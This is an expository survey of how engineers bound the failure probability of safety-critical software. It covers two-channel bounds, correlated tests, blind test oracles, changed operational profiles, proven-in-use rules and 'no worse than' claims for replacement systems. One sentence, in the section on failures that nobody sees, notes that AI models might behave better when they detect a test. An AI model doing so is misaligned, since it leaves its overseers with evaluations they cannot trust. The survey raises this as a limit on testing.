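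This argument treats pA and pB as known numbers, but in practice the assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a safety requirement, the assessor should worry that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that the two channels share such a flaw, and assume the system is certain to fail if they do. The bound then becomes approximately C + pA × pB.

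Their example uses 10^-5 for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. With a pA of 10^-3 and a pB of 10^-2, the system's failure probability is at most about 2 × 10^-5. A pB of 10^-2 requires only 99% confidence that the backup is perfect. More confidence hardly helps, because almost all of the upper bound then comes from C. In a similar example in *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a pB of 10^-3 reduces the bound only to 1.1 × 10^-5.

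An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a failure of this shared kind. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed, so a proof that the device worked perfectly would not have helped.

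Littlewood and Rushby also describe a method that avoids C, which Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo. The assessor states a bound and a level of confidence for each channel, then multiplies the bounds and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 10^-4 and 90% sure that pB is below 10^-4 can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10^-8. This bound is far stricter than 2 × 10^-5, but the assessor has a 15% doubt about it.

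Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examined what happens when an assessor keeps Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions while updating on test results from each channel. The results can be absurd. The assumptions imply that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so if A fails even once on a demand that B handles correctly, the assessor has to conclude that B is perfect and that the whole system will never fail.

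If B fails even once, the assessor has to treat the system as no better than A alone. This is extremely cautious, since B may still handle most of the demands on which A fails. An assessor who records only whether the whole system failed is not cautious enough. If B fails and A succeeds, that assessor counts the demand as a success and becomes more confident, even though B's failure has disproved the claim that B is perfect.

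Popov found that when neither channel fails during the test, the updated beliefs still satisfy Littlewood and Rushby's two assumptions. But B's chance of being perfect may no longer be independent of A's failure probability, even if it was before the test. In that case the assessor can't simply multiply the average values of pA and pB.

Popov's results don't refute the inequality. They matter because an assumption that is cautious for predicting failures can be unsafe for learning from them. Assessors can avoid the absurd result by using a realistic model of B's failures to learn from the tests and adding the pessimistic assumption only when they predict how the system will behave. They would still need to allow for any link between their updated beliefs about the two channels.

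### An explanation of aviation's record

Aviation regulators approve software without estimating its failure rate, and that software has a very good service record. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that fault-freeness explains why this approach works. The DO-178C guidance sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, 69 for the next level, 62 for the third and 26 for the fourth. Most of the work is examining requirements and code without running the program. Reviewers don't expect to find faults at this stage, and they would distrust the development process if they did. This work can't measure a failure rate, but it can increase confidence that the software has no faults.

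On this account, regulators implicitly rely on a high probability π that the software has no faults, with test flights as protection in case it does. An aircraft type may make 10^8 to 10^9 flights in its lifetime but only about 1,000 before certification, which is far too few to add much to a prediction for the whole lifetime. Rushby and colleagues reply that regulators initially need confidence only in the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. Those flights then add to the evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger.

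Suppose that π, the chance that the software has no faults, is 0.9 and that the first aircraft make 4,000 flights in six months. After 1,000 failure-free test flights, the worst-case chance that all 4,000 succeed is 0.945. If they do, the record is 5,000 failure-free flights, and the worst-case chance that the next 20,000 also succeed is again 0.945. Multiplying these gives 0.89, which is below the guaranteed minimum of 0.9. The product is too low because each figure assumes a different worst-case failure rate, and the software can't have both.

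The record is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because software with a very low failure rate could have produced the same history. The A330's flight control software, for example, had a dangerous fault that stayed hidden for about 28 million flight hours. Even if π is 0.99 for each software function, the probability that a whole aircraft's software is fault-free can be much lower. If an aircraft has a hundred critical software functions and each independently has a 99% chance of being fault-free, the chance that all of them are is only 37%. To raise it to 90%, each function needs a π of about 0.999.

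Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to find realistic values of π. Researchers could ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met all seven objectives in one section of DO-178C and estimate how many would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They could also count how many such systems have never failed in this way in service. Certifiers have rarely seen such estimates proved right or wrong, and the count would include any systems with faults that are still hidden.

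## When the record is not a fair sample of future operation

A fault that stays hidden for decades in one kind of service may appear within days in another, so a failure-free record supports a claim about future operation only if past operation was a fair sample of it. The usual formulas assume that the software and the mix of inputs stay the same, that runs are independent, and that the check for failures is perfect. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* stresses the last of these assumptions. A failure-free record does not show whether any of them hold.

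### Runs that are not independent

Software failures often come in clusters. One failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely, or the inputs may change so gradually that they stay in a range that causes failures for many cycles. Successes can cluster too, for example if a tester runs a long series of easy cases.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how doubt about independence affects a claim. They used a model with two unknowns, the pfd, q, and the chance r that a system that has just failed will also fail on the next demand. The probability of n demands without a failure is then

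(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − r)q/(1 − q))^(n−1)

If r equals q, a failure does not affect the next demand, and the formula reduces to (1 − q)^n. For small q, the probability of passing is close to e^(−(1−r)qn), so correlation has the same effect as running fewer tests. If r is 0.5, n tests count as n/2 independent ones, and if r is 0.9, they count as n/10. If r is 1, the whole test amounts to a single demand, so a system with a pfd of 10^-4 has a 99.99% chance of passing, however many demands the testers run.

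An assessor who knew r could run more tests to compensate for the correlation. Salako and Zhao's assessor doesn't know r, and states only the probability that successive runs are positively correlated (r above q) and the probability that they are negatively correlated (r below q). For a long test, the worst prior that fits these beliefs assigns the probability of positive correlation to systems that just miss the required bound, and sets r to 1 for those systems.

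When there are no failures, doubt about positive correlation matters a great deal, while doubt about negative correlation hardly matters. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor of a reactor protection system is initially 63% sure that its pfd is at most 10^-4, with a 5% doubt in each direction about independence. By their formula, confidence rises to about 83% after 20,000 clean demands, then falls to 65% after 100,000 and 17% after a million. With certainty about independence, confidence would be 95% after 20,000 and almost 100% after 100,000.

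Confidence falls because correlated tests become a better explanation of the failure-free record than high reliability. A system is likely to pass a million independent demands only if its pfd is around 10^-6 or lower. The assessor initially gave that only a 1% chance, compared with a 5% chance that the tests were correlated. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls to zero for any smooth prior that includes some doubt about independence, however small.

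The next table applies the formula from their second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, to the earlier CBI example. In that example, an assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 10^-10 and wants to show that it is at most 10^-8. In the last column, the assessor is instead 90% sure that the software has no faults.

| Failure-free runs | Confidence in 10^-8, independence certain | Confidence with 1% doubt about independence | Same 1% doubt, 90% sure of no faults |
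|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10^8 | 96.0% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 10^9 | 99.999% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 10^10 | almost 100% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| 10^11 | almost 100% | 0.4% | 98.9% |

For a modest claim, a 1% doubt only raises the number of runs needed for 95% confidence from 75.5 million to 89 million. Confidence in the third column collapses only after tens of billions of runs, when even a system with a pfd of 10^-10 would probably have failed. In the last column, confidence levels off at about θ/(θ + δ), where δ is the doubt about independence, because fault-free software can complete any number of runs without failing.

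This ceiling is the more practical problem. With θ at 0.9 and δ at 5%, confidence can never reach 95%. A small doubt about independence can also raise the bound sharply. In an example from the second paper, 100,000 failure-free runs give 99% confidence in a bound of 4.7 × 10^-5 if the assessor is sure of independence. A doubt of 0.35% raises that bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. Confidence of 99% leaves room for only 1% doubt in total, and further testing does not reduce the doubt about correlation.

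### When a failure helps

A record with one failure can support more confidence than a record with none. If runs were perfectly correlated, the system would fail on all of them or on none, so a single failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation.

The size of the effect depends on the length of the record. If the pfd cannot be lower than 10^-15, the assessor with a 1% doubt about independence has a worst-case confidence in the 10^-8 bound of about 94% after 10^11 runs with one isolated failure, but only 0.4% after the same number of runs with none. After 10^9 runs, the confidence is 0.15% with one failure and 98.8% with none. At any length that testers are likely to reach, a failure lowers confidence in the bound.

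*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that consecutive failures require much more testing than isolated ones. But if failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least θ, worst-case confidence is zero and no further testing can raise it.

These results are worst cases, and most real correlation is probably far from perfect. If the assessor could show that r is never above 0.9, the collapse would not occur, and the assessor would need at most ten times as many tests. Engineers can support such a claim for some systems by resetting the software between demands and drawing the demands in random order. The claim is harder to support for a vehicle or an aircraft, because its internal state and the weather around it persist from one minute to the next. The model also assumes that the correlation stays the same throughout, and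 it can't represent failures that recur with the seasons.

### Failures that nobody sees

A test can also show no failures because the equipment missed them. Automated testing depends on a harness, which feeds inputs to the software, and a checker or "oracle", which decides whether each output is right. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so how far the harness and checker could be trusted had become a more important limit on confidence.

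Extra tests can make up for a checker that misses a known share of failures, but not for a chance that it misses all the failures that matter. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software is good enough, and the other 10% is the chance that it is bad. Bad software will eventually fail a long enough test if the checker works, but will pass every time if the checker is blind to its failures. After unlimited clean testing, the confidence is therefore

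P(good) / (P(good) + P(bad and checker blind))

| Chance that the checker is blind | Highest confidence if this is unrelated to the software | Highest confidence if the checker is blind only when the software is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 90.0% |

In the bottom right-hand cell, testing does not raise the initial 90%, because if the software is bad, the checker cannot detect its failures. The 32-core computer could run enough tests for 10^-9 in five days, but even a year of testing would leave the figure at 90%.

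The right-hand column is plausible because the developers and whoever wrote the checker may share a mistaken specification. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this link in a safety argument that combines statistical testing with a formal proof. The proof depends on the specification and the tests depend on the checker, and doubt about the specification is likely to increase doubt about the checker.

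In one plausible example from Littlewood and Wright's paper, adding the proof cuts the doubt left by testing by two-thirds. But for some combinations of beliefs, a successful proof lowers overall confidence. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this would happen with real experts and systems. Their result shows that an assessor shouldn't simply multiply the doubts from two arguments that share a specification.

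Testers can reduce doubt about a checker by giving it outputs they know to be wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the checker is blind, as in the worst case of the table, and that a blind checker would have a 10% chance of passing this test. If the checker passes, the ceiling rises from 94.7% to 99.4%. The test helps only if the planted mistakes resemble the real ones, and testers who share a misunderstanding with the developers won't think to plant the mistakes it causes.

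The same arithmetic applies to a test harness that never generates the dangerous inputs, and to a system that behaves better when it detects a test, as AI models might. Developers of driverless cars now commonly test selected traffic scenarios instead of counting miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as more efficient but calls for a firmer statistical basis. According to Salako and Muhammad, that basis would include rules for when to stop testing and support for claims that the simulation matches reality.

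### Logs without failure types

Even when the checker catches every failure, the log may not record the type of each one. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows each planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a hazard.

If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, later sensor data can show whether that was safe. If it brakes, the danger may never develop, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Because this analysis takes work, a company's log may record only successes and failures.

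Salako and Muhammad compared the worst-case conclusions from such a coarse log with those from a detailed one. Their assessor is 90% sure that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10^-10 per decision, and assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10^-15. The assessor wants 95% confidence in an upper bound on the total.

With no failures, the two logs give identical results because there is nothing to classify. If the monitor fails once, just after reaching 95% confidence at about 9 × 10^11 decisions, an assessor with the coarse log needs roughly 10^10 more failure-free decisions to get back to 95%, while an assessor with the detailed log needs about 10^13.

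After such a long record, the bound that the assessor can claim is less than 1% above the engineering goal. A monitor that meets the goal and one that just misses the bound therefore fail almost equally often in total, so a failure of unknown type is little evidence for either. A failure logged as a missed hazard can be much stronger evidence. In the worst case, nearly all failures of the good monitor are false alarms, and it misses a hazard only once in 10^15 decisions, while nearly all failures of the bad monitor are missed hazards. A missed hazard is then about 110,000 times as likely to have come from the bad monitor.

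The thousandfold gap depends on how close the bound is to the goal. With a bound of 10^-8, about a hundred times the goal, the same formulas give totals of about 1.62 billion decisions for the coarse log and 1.71 billion for the detailed one, a difference of only 5%. Prior beliefs matter more. If the assessor has a lower limit only for the total failure probability, and not for each type of failure, a good monitor might never miss a hazard. One labelled failure then permanently reduces worst-case confidence to zero, whereas with the coarse log confidence can still recover.

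CBI uses the worst possible prior, but it guarantees the worst case only for the evidence and failure model it is given. For any given prior, the result from the coarse log is a weighted average of the results for each possible combination of failure types, so the result for the combination that actually occurred can be much worse.

When failures are unlabelled, Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst case for every possible combination of failure types and report the lowest. Two unlabelled failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each. The result is safe but can be very pessimistic, which gives companies a reason to record failure types. The study's failure rates are illustrative, and it assumes that the labels in the detailed log are correct.

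### The same software in different use

A change in the operational profile can make unchanged software less reliable, because its pfd is an average over the kinds of demand it receives, weighted by how common each kind is:

pfd = s1 × q1 + s2 × q2 + ...

Suppose a program handles ordinary demands very well but is much worse at a rare kind. Here s1 is the share of ordinary demands, and q1 is the chance of failure on one of them.

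| Kind of demand | Chance of failure | Share during the record | Share after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10^-7 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Rare | 5 × 10^-4 | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Resulting pfd** | | **6 × 10^-7** | **5 × 10^-5** |

This program has a 17% chance of handling the 3 million demands in the record without a failure. If it does, an assessor would claim a pfd below 10^-6 with 95% confidence, and the claim would be true before the change. After the change, the same program fails about once in 20,000 demands, 50 times the claimed limit.

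An assessor who knows how the shares have changed can correct for this. Each term in the sum grows by at most the largest factor by which any share has grown, so the pfd does too. In this example, the rare demands become 100 times as common, so the assessor has to weaken the claim from 10^-6 to 10^-4. If the new use includes a kind of demand that never occurred during the record, the factor is infinite and the record supports no limit on the pfd.

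Testing the rare demands directly is usually better than weakening the claim. The original record contained only about 3,000 of them, enough to show a failure probability below 10^-3 on such demands. If the program handled 300,000 rare demands without a failure, that bound would fall to 10^-5. Combined with the bound of 10^-6 for ordinary demands, this would support a pfd below about 2 × 10^-6 under the new shares, with at least 90% confidence.

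This correction works only if the assessor divides the demands correctly. In the A330 failure, sensor spikes were dangerous only when they came 1.2 seconds apart, and nobody knew to count those separately. If airlines had fitted sensors that produced such spikes a hundred times as often, the fleet would have had a pitch-down about every 280,000 flight hours on average, instead of every 28 million.

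For driverless cars, the mix of conditions is itself uncertain. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, models the accident risk per mile as a weighted average of the risks in different road and weather conditions, with both the risks and the weights unknown. He finds that accident-free driving can raise the predicted risk.

The predicted accident risk can rise after accident-free driving if the car meets difficult conditions more often than expected. Suppose the assessor estimates the risk at 10^-8 per mile in clear weather and 10^-6 in snow, and expects 1% of miles to be in snow, as confidently as if that share had been observed over 10,000 earlier miles. The car then drives 10,000 miles without an accident, 3,000 of them in snow. The expected share of snow rises to 15.5%, while 3,000 accident-free miles barely change the estimate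 of a one-in-a-million risk. The predicted risk per mile rises about eightfold, from 2 × 10^-8 to 1.6 × 10^-7.

A model that treats all miles alike would count the same drive as 10,000 miles of favorable evidence. Popov finds that such models can be too optimistic even when they use CBI, because the worst-case prior for a single average risk does not account for changes in the conditions that determine that risk.

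## Software changes and the claim that the new version is no worse

A program's failure rate can also change when developers change the program. The simplest response is to start a new record after every update, but few records would then become long enough to be useful. The fleet of a thousand aircraft would have to fly for about nine years without a failure to show a rate below 10^-7 per hour with 95% confidence, which would be impossible if its software changed every two years.

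### Rules that require an unchanged system

Engineers sometimes want to use a familiar product that nobody has assessed under IEC 61508. According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), the standard allows this only if the product is "proven in use", and the end user is responsible for ensuring the safety system meets the requirements.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets the conditions for reusing existing software. The hardware and the demand profile must be identical in the old and new uses. Every combination of inputs, order of execution and timing in the new use must have occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency. Even then, developers can use this route only for the two lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels. For software that runs continuously, those two levels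 cover failure rates down to 10^-7 per hour, where ultra-high reliability begins.

The general rule for hardware and complete subsystems seems less strict. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* explains that if the earlier conditions of use differed in any way, the claim must also rely on analysis and testing.

Nuclear regulators take a similar view of software in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), which gives the common position of eleven organisations from nine countries. A plant operator can use past experience only if the software version, configuration, functions and inputs match those of the system under review. That experience then counts as a factory or site test would, not as evidence of good design. Uncontrolled changes to the code may make the experience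 worthless. The task force also warns that customers may not notice when a supplier replaces a conventional sensor with one that contains software, so operators need a way to detect such changes.

Daniels and Tudor, who doubt most statistical claims about software, also conclude in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free operation unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. They compare this with airframe stress tests, which follow the same rule.

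### Operating hours that don't fit the claim

Developers often hope that many hours of failure-free operation will be enough to show that their software is reliable. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) describes being asked to evaluate such a claim for the US nuclear regulator. A company and its partner argued that their software was suitable for new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

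Ladkin and Littlewood heard from assessors that many developers want to "put in the numbers" and read off a safety level. In their example, a client wants to use an operating system for a function that must fail less than once in 10^7 hours. The client has logs of about 10^8 failure-free hours, roughly twice what the standard formula requires for 99% confidence.

However, the formula assumes a series of comparable runs, and an operating system keeps information in memory from startup to shutdown. One run is therefore a whole session, and its input is everything the system received during that session, including the timing. Almost every such input sequence in the logs will have occurred only once. To use the formula, the client would have to show that the same sequences will occur with the same frequencies in future sessions, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could do so.

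Two examples show how a small difference can matter. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records usually leave out maintenance sessions. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though the old and new inputs otherwise match. In the second example, developers assured assessors that they had deliberately kept their software from depending on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

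If "identical" is taken literally, hardly any operating record would count. That seems too strict when an assessor can measure how the use has changed, because the assessor can then reweight the known kinds of demand. The maintenance mode is dangerous because it is a kind of demand that never appears in the record. Changing the program is a harder problem, because a new line of code can alter the chance of failure on every kind of demand. Reweighting doesn't help with that, so the assessor needs some other reason to treat the old version's record as evidence about the new version.

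### Rules that compare a system with its predecessor

Some regulators supply that connection by asking whether a new system is at least as safe as an existing one. French railway law calls this principle "globally at least equivalent". For local freight lines, *Décret n° 2017-439 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) requires new systems and later modifications of them to have an overall level of safety at least equal to that of existing systems with comparable functions.

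The French government's *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) has a similar rule for local passenger lines. It allows comparison with either the line's existing level of safety or lines that offer comparable services. Applicants for a new authorisation must demonstrate equivalence using the risk assessment principles in EU Regulation 402/2013. Under *Décret n° 2019-525 du 27 mai 2019* (2019), infrastructure managers on the main network apply the same regulation when they change their operating rules.

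The US Food and Drug Administration's simplified approval process for medical devices, 510(k), requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The nuclear task force's similar recommendation for upgrades is that regulators may require replacement software to have a reliability target at least as good as the old system's.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that industries had long relied on claims that a new system is no worse than the old one without defining them formally or working out what they imply. An assessor is rarely certain of such a claim, and the doubts can add up over several changes. If an assessor is 90% sure of each of five successive comparisons, the assessor is guaranteed only 50% confidence that the fifth replacement is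 no worse than the original system.

### How often repairs go wrong

Many repairs are faulty, so a program is not necessarily better after a programmer has tried to fix a known fault. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) studied repairs to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the relative timing of simultaneous operations, the figure was 39%. Lack of familiarity with the code was one likely reason, since developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

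Capers Jones, quoted in *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), gives a lower estimate of about 7% for repairs that add a new defect, though the share has exceeded 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs. The two estimates may differ partly because a fix can be incorrect without adding a new defect, for example if it removes only part of the original fault.

Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story about a well-meant change to the Linux kernel. Someone noticed that the kernel did not clear part of its memory at startup, and wrote code to clear it. The random-number generator had been using the leftover contents as its starting value, so it and some important kernel functions stopped working properly.

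The chance of introducing a new fault grows with the number of repairs in a release. If each repair independently has a 7% chance of adding a fault, a release with ten repairs has about a 52% chance of containing at least one new fault. The release may still be better if the old faults caused more failures than the new ones do, but this is less likely when the old faults very rarely caused failures. Suppose a repair removes one of the IBM faults that caused an error only once in 5,000 years. If the repair has a 7% chance of adding a fault that causes an error more than once in 350 years, it makes errors more frequent on average.

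These error rates come from general-purpose software, and developers of critical systems check their changes more carefully. Even so, the rates are a good reason to treat "no worse" as a claim that may be false, and to assign it a probability.

### A model of the no-worse-than claim

Nuclear analysts already had a statistical method for using the records of older systems to assess a new one. They treat the old and new systems as members of one family, use the old records to estimate how failure rates vary within it, and apply the result to the new system. Littlewood and colleagues see two drawbacks. The assessor has to specify a full prior for the family, and it is often hard to show that software systems from different settings are similar enough to belong to the same family.

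They therefore applied conservative Bayesian inference to a simpler case, in which a new system, B, replaces an old one, A, and does the same job in the same environment. Nuclear plants often replace a custom-built protection system in this way. The assessor states two beliefs:

- With confidence 1 − α, the old system's pfd is at most p_A.
- With confidence φ, the new system's pfd is no higher than the old system's.

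The assessor states no separate belief about the new system. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse, so p_A = 0.001, α = 0.01 and φ = 0.9.

If both beliefs are true, the new system's pfd must be 0.001 or lower. There is a 1% chance that the first belief is false and a 10% chance that the second is. In the worst case these possibilities never coincide, which leaves a probability of φ − α, or 0.89, that both beliefs are true. The new pfd could then be exactly 0.001. In the remaining 11% of the prior, the new system could fail on every demand. The worst-case expected pfd before testing is therefore

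0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111

or, in general,

1 − (φ − α)(1 − p_A)

This formula applies when φ is greater than α. Otherwise, the two beliefs may never be true together, and the worst case is a system that fails on every demand. Testing can't improve this worst case, because the stated beliefs don't guarantee any probability that the system is better.

A worst-case expected pfd of 0.111 is useless for a protection system, but it falls to 0.00513 after ten failure-free tests of the new system and to 0.00104 after 1,000.

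This is the same calculation Bishop and colleagues used for a single system, with 89% confidence that the new system's pfd is at most 0.001. In this version of the model, the old system serves only as the assessor's reason for that 89% confidence.

### Why the result never falls below the old bound

After 10,000 failure-free tests, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.00100 to three significant figures, and further testing cannot bring it below 0.001. Bishop and colleagues' result has the same kind of lower limit, but here the limit comes from both beliefs together, because the old pfd may be exactly 0.001 and a new system that is "no worse" may be exactly as good as the old one.

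Greater confidence that the new system is no worse doesn't remove the floor on its worst-case expected probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the assessor knows that the old system's pfd is exactly 0.001 and is certain that the new system is no worse, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.001 before testing, and successful tests don't lower it. The model could be very useful for a system that needs a pfd of 0.001, since 1,000 successful tests bring the worst-case expected pfd close to the floor. But even millions of successful tests can't justify a claim, under this model, that the new system's pfd is ten times lower than the old bound.

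Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the assessor should state how likely it is that the old system is much better than p_A. The simplest way is to give a probability, π, that the old system has no relevant faults. If it has none, and the new system is no worse, then the new system has none either. The probability that both are fault-free is at least φ + π − 1. With φ = 0.9 and π = 0.5, this is 0.4, because in the worst case the 10% chance that the new system is worse lies entirely within the cases where the old one is fault-free.

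The next table shows the worst-case expected pfd when φ is 0.9 and the assessor is still 99% sure that the old pfd is at most 0.001.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | No belief about fault-freeness | Old system fault-free with probability 0.5 | Old system fault-free with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 | 0.000061 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 | 0.0000061 |

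The belief that the system is fault-free makes little difference after ten tests, but after 10,000, a 0.5 probability that it is fault-free reduces the worst case to 3.7 × 10^-5, about 27 times lower than the floor. The floor disappears because each additional success makes a fault-free system more likely relative to any system with a fault.

The assessor doesn't need great confidence to benefit. After several thousand tests, the worst case is about the same as the expected pfd from a flat prior if φ + π − 1 is 0.12. An assessor who is 90% sure that the new system is no worse would reach that value by giving the old system only about a 22% chance of being fault-free.

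However, this approach usually does not work for repairs. If developers are changing the program because it failed in the relevant way, the old version certainly had a fault, so π is zero. An assessor might believe that the repair removed the last fault, but that belief is about the new version and needs separate evidence. The model is more helpful when an old system with a good record is being replaced for another reason, such as obsolete hardware.

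### Why the old system's record makes an optimistic prior

Sometimes the assessor has enough data to give a complete distribution for the old system's pfd. If they are also certain that the new system is no worse, they can use that distribution as the prior for the new system and update it with the new test results. This shortcut seems easy, and also cautious because the prior gives the new system no credit for any improvement.

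Littlewood and colleagues show that this shortcut is optimistic. Their example uses a beta distribution, which plays the same role for demands as the gamma distribution does for hours. A Beta(a, b) prior has a mean of a/(a + b), and n failure-free demands turn it into Beta(a, b + n). The old system's distribution is Beta(0.9, 900), with a mean of about 0.001. After 100,000 failure-free tests, the shortcut gives an expected pfd of

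0.9/(0.9 + 900 + 100,000) ≈ 8.9 × 10^-6

The worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 2.63 × 10^-5, about three times higher. The table compares the two methods for different amounts of testing and also gives the worst case for an assessor who is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Old distribution used as prior | Worst case, certainly no worse (φ = 1) | Worst case, φ = 0.9 |
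|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10^-4 | 5.0 × 10^-4 | 6.5 × 10^-4 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10^-5 | 1.4 × 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 |
| 100,000 | 8.9 × 10^-6 | 2.6 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |

Before testing, the shortcut is cautious, because it gives the same expected pfd as the worst case for φ = 1. It becomes optimistic once the new system starts passing tests.

Suppose the old system is equally likely to be terrible, with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10^-2, or excellent, with a pfd of 10^-5. The developers then make a change that would make a terrible system middling, with a pfd of 10^-3, but leave an excellent one unchanged. The new system is never worse than the old one, and before testing its expected pfd is about ten times lower.

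The new system passes 1,000 tests. A terrible system would almost never do this, so an assessor who uses the old distribution concludes that the system must be excellent and reports an expected pfd of about 1.0 × 10^-5. But the improvement also made the remaining problem harder to detect, because a middling system has a 37% chance of passing. An assessor who allows for this finds a 27% chance that the system is middling and an expected pfd of 2.8 × 10^-4, about 27 times higher.

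The worst prior in the beta example works in the same way. Under this prior, with 100,000 tests, any old system with a pfd above about 3.6 × 10^-5 has improved to exactly that value, and any better system has stayed the same. This puts about 95% of the prior probability at 3.6 × 10^-5. A system with that pfd has about a 3% chance of passing the tests, while a system with the old average pfd of 0.001 has practically no chance.

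In the last column, too, testing can't bring the expected pfd below a limit, which here is 8.6 × 10^-5. There is a 10% chance that the old system's pfd is below this value, and the worst prior assigns the 10% doubt about the new system to exactly those cases. With 100,000 tests, the shortcut gives a figure that is too low by a factor of almost 13.

Doubt about the claim that the new version is no worse can thus cancel the claim's benefit. Littlewood and colleagues compare their results with the classical rule for 99% confidence. An assessor with φ = 0.9 needs 100,000 tests to reach an expected pfd of 1.14 × 10^-4, while the classical rule requires only about 40,400 to support the same number as an upper bound. With φ = 1, the worst case after 100,000 tests is 2.63 × 10^-5, and the classical rule requires 175,000 tests to support that number. An expected value and a 99% bound are different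 claims, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of the assessor's doubt.

### Where else the warning applies

The result also affects Littlewood and Wright's 1997 rules for testing a system after a failure, which apply the earlier test results to the repaired version. Those rules seemed cautious as long as the repair did no harm. Suppose a system fails on its first demand, and the repaired version then passes 6,634 tests. The rule based on a flat prior gives 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10^-3. If the assessor knows only that the repair did no harm, the worst-case confidence is below 0.01%.

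The figure is so low because of the flat prior. After a failure on the first demand, that prior leaves only about a one in a million chance that the pfd is below 10^-3. Nearly all the remaining probability is on very unreliable systems, which the repair may have improved to just above 10^-3, where they have about a 0.13% chance of passing. Few assessors would take this possibility seriously, but it shows that the 99% depends on the unstated assumption that a repair doesn't turn obvious failures into rare ones. Repairs may well do this, since testers tend to find and remove the most frequent causes of failure first.

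Redefining "no worse" would not solve the problem. Littlewood and colleagues suggest studying a definition based on the two distributions, under which the new system is no worse if it is at least as likely as the old one to have a pfd below any given value. The change from terrible to middling satisfies this definition, but the shortcut is still 27 times too optimistic.

The same mathematics applies when engineers move unchanged software to a new environment that they believe is no more demanding than the old one, with φ as their confidence in that belief. Using the program's old pfd distribution as the prior is again optimistic, even if the new environment is certain to be less demanding. The belief may also be false, as it was when the Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4.

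### Where φ comes from

Littlewood and colleagues chose their values of φ only as illustrations, and they knew of no case in which an assessor had put a number on such a belief. They suggest several kinds of evidence that might support one.

For a repair, the assessor can start from the success rate of earlier repairs. Programmers intend to reduce the failure rate and succeed more often than not, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for φ. In the first example, lowering φ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the worst-case expected pfd before testing from 0.111 to 0.51. After 1,000 successful tests, the increase is much smaller, from 0.00104 to 0.0013. But with φ = 0.5, the chance that the old system was fault-free would have to exceed 50% to remove the floor.

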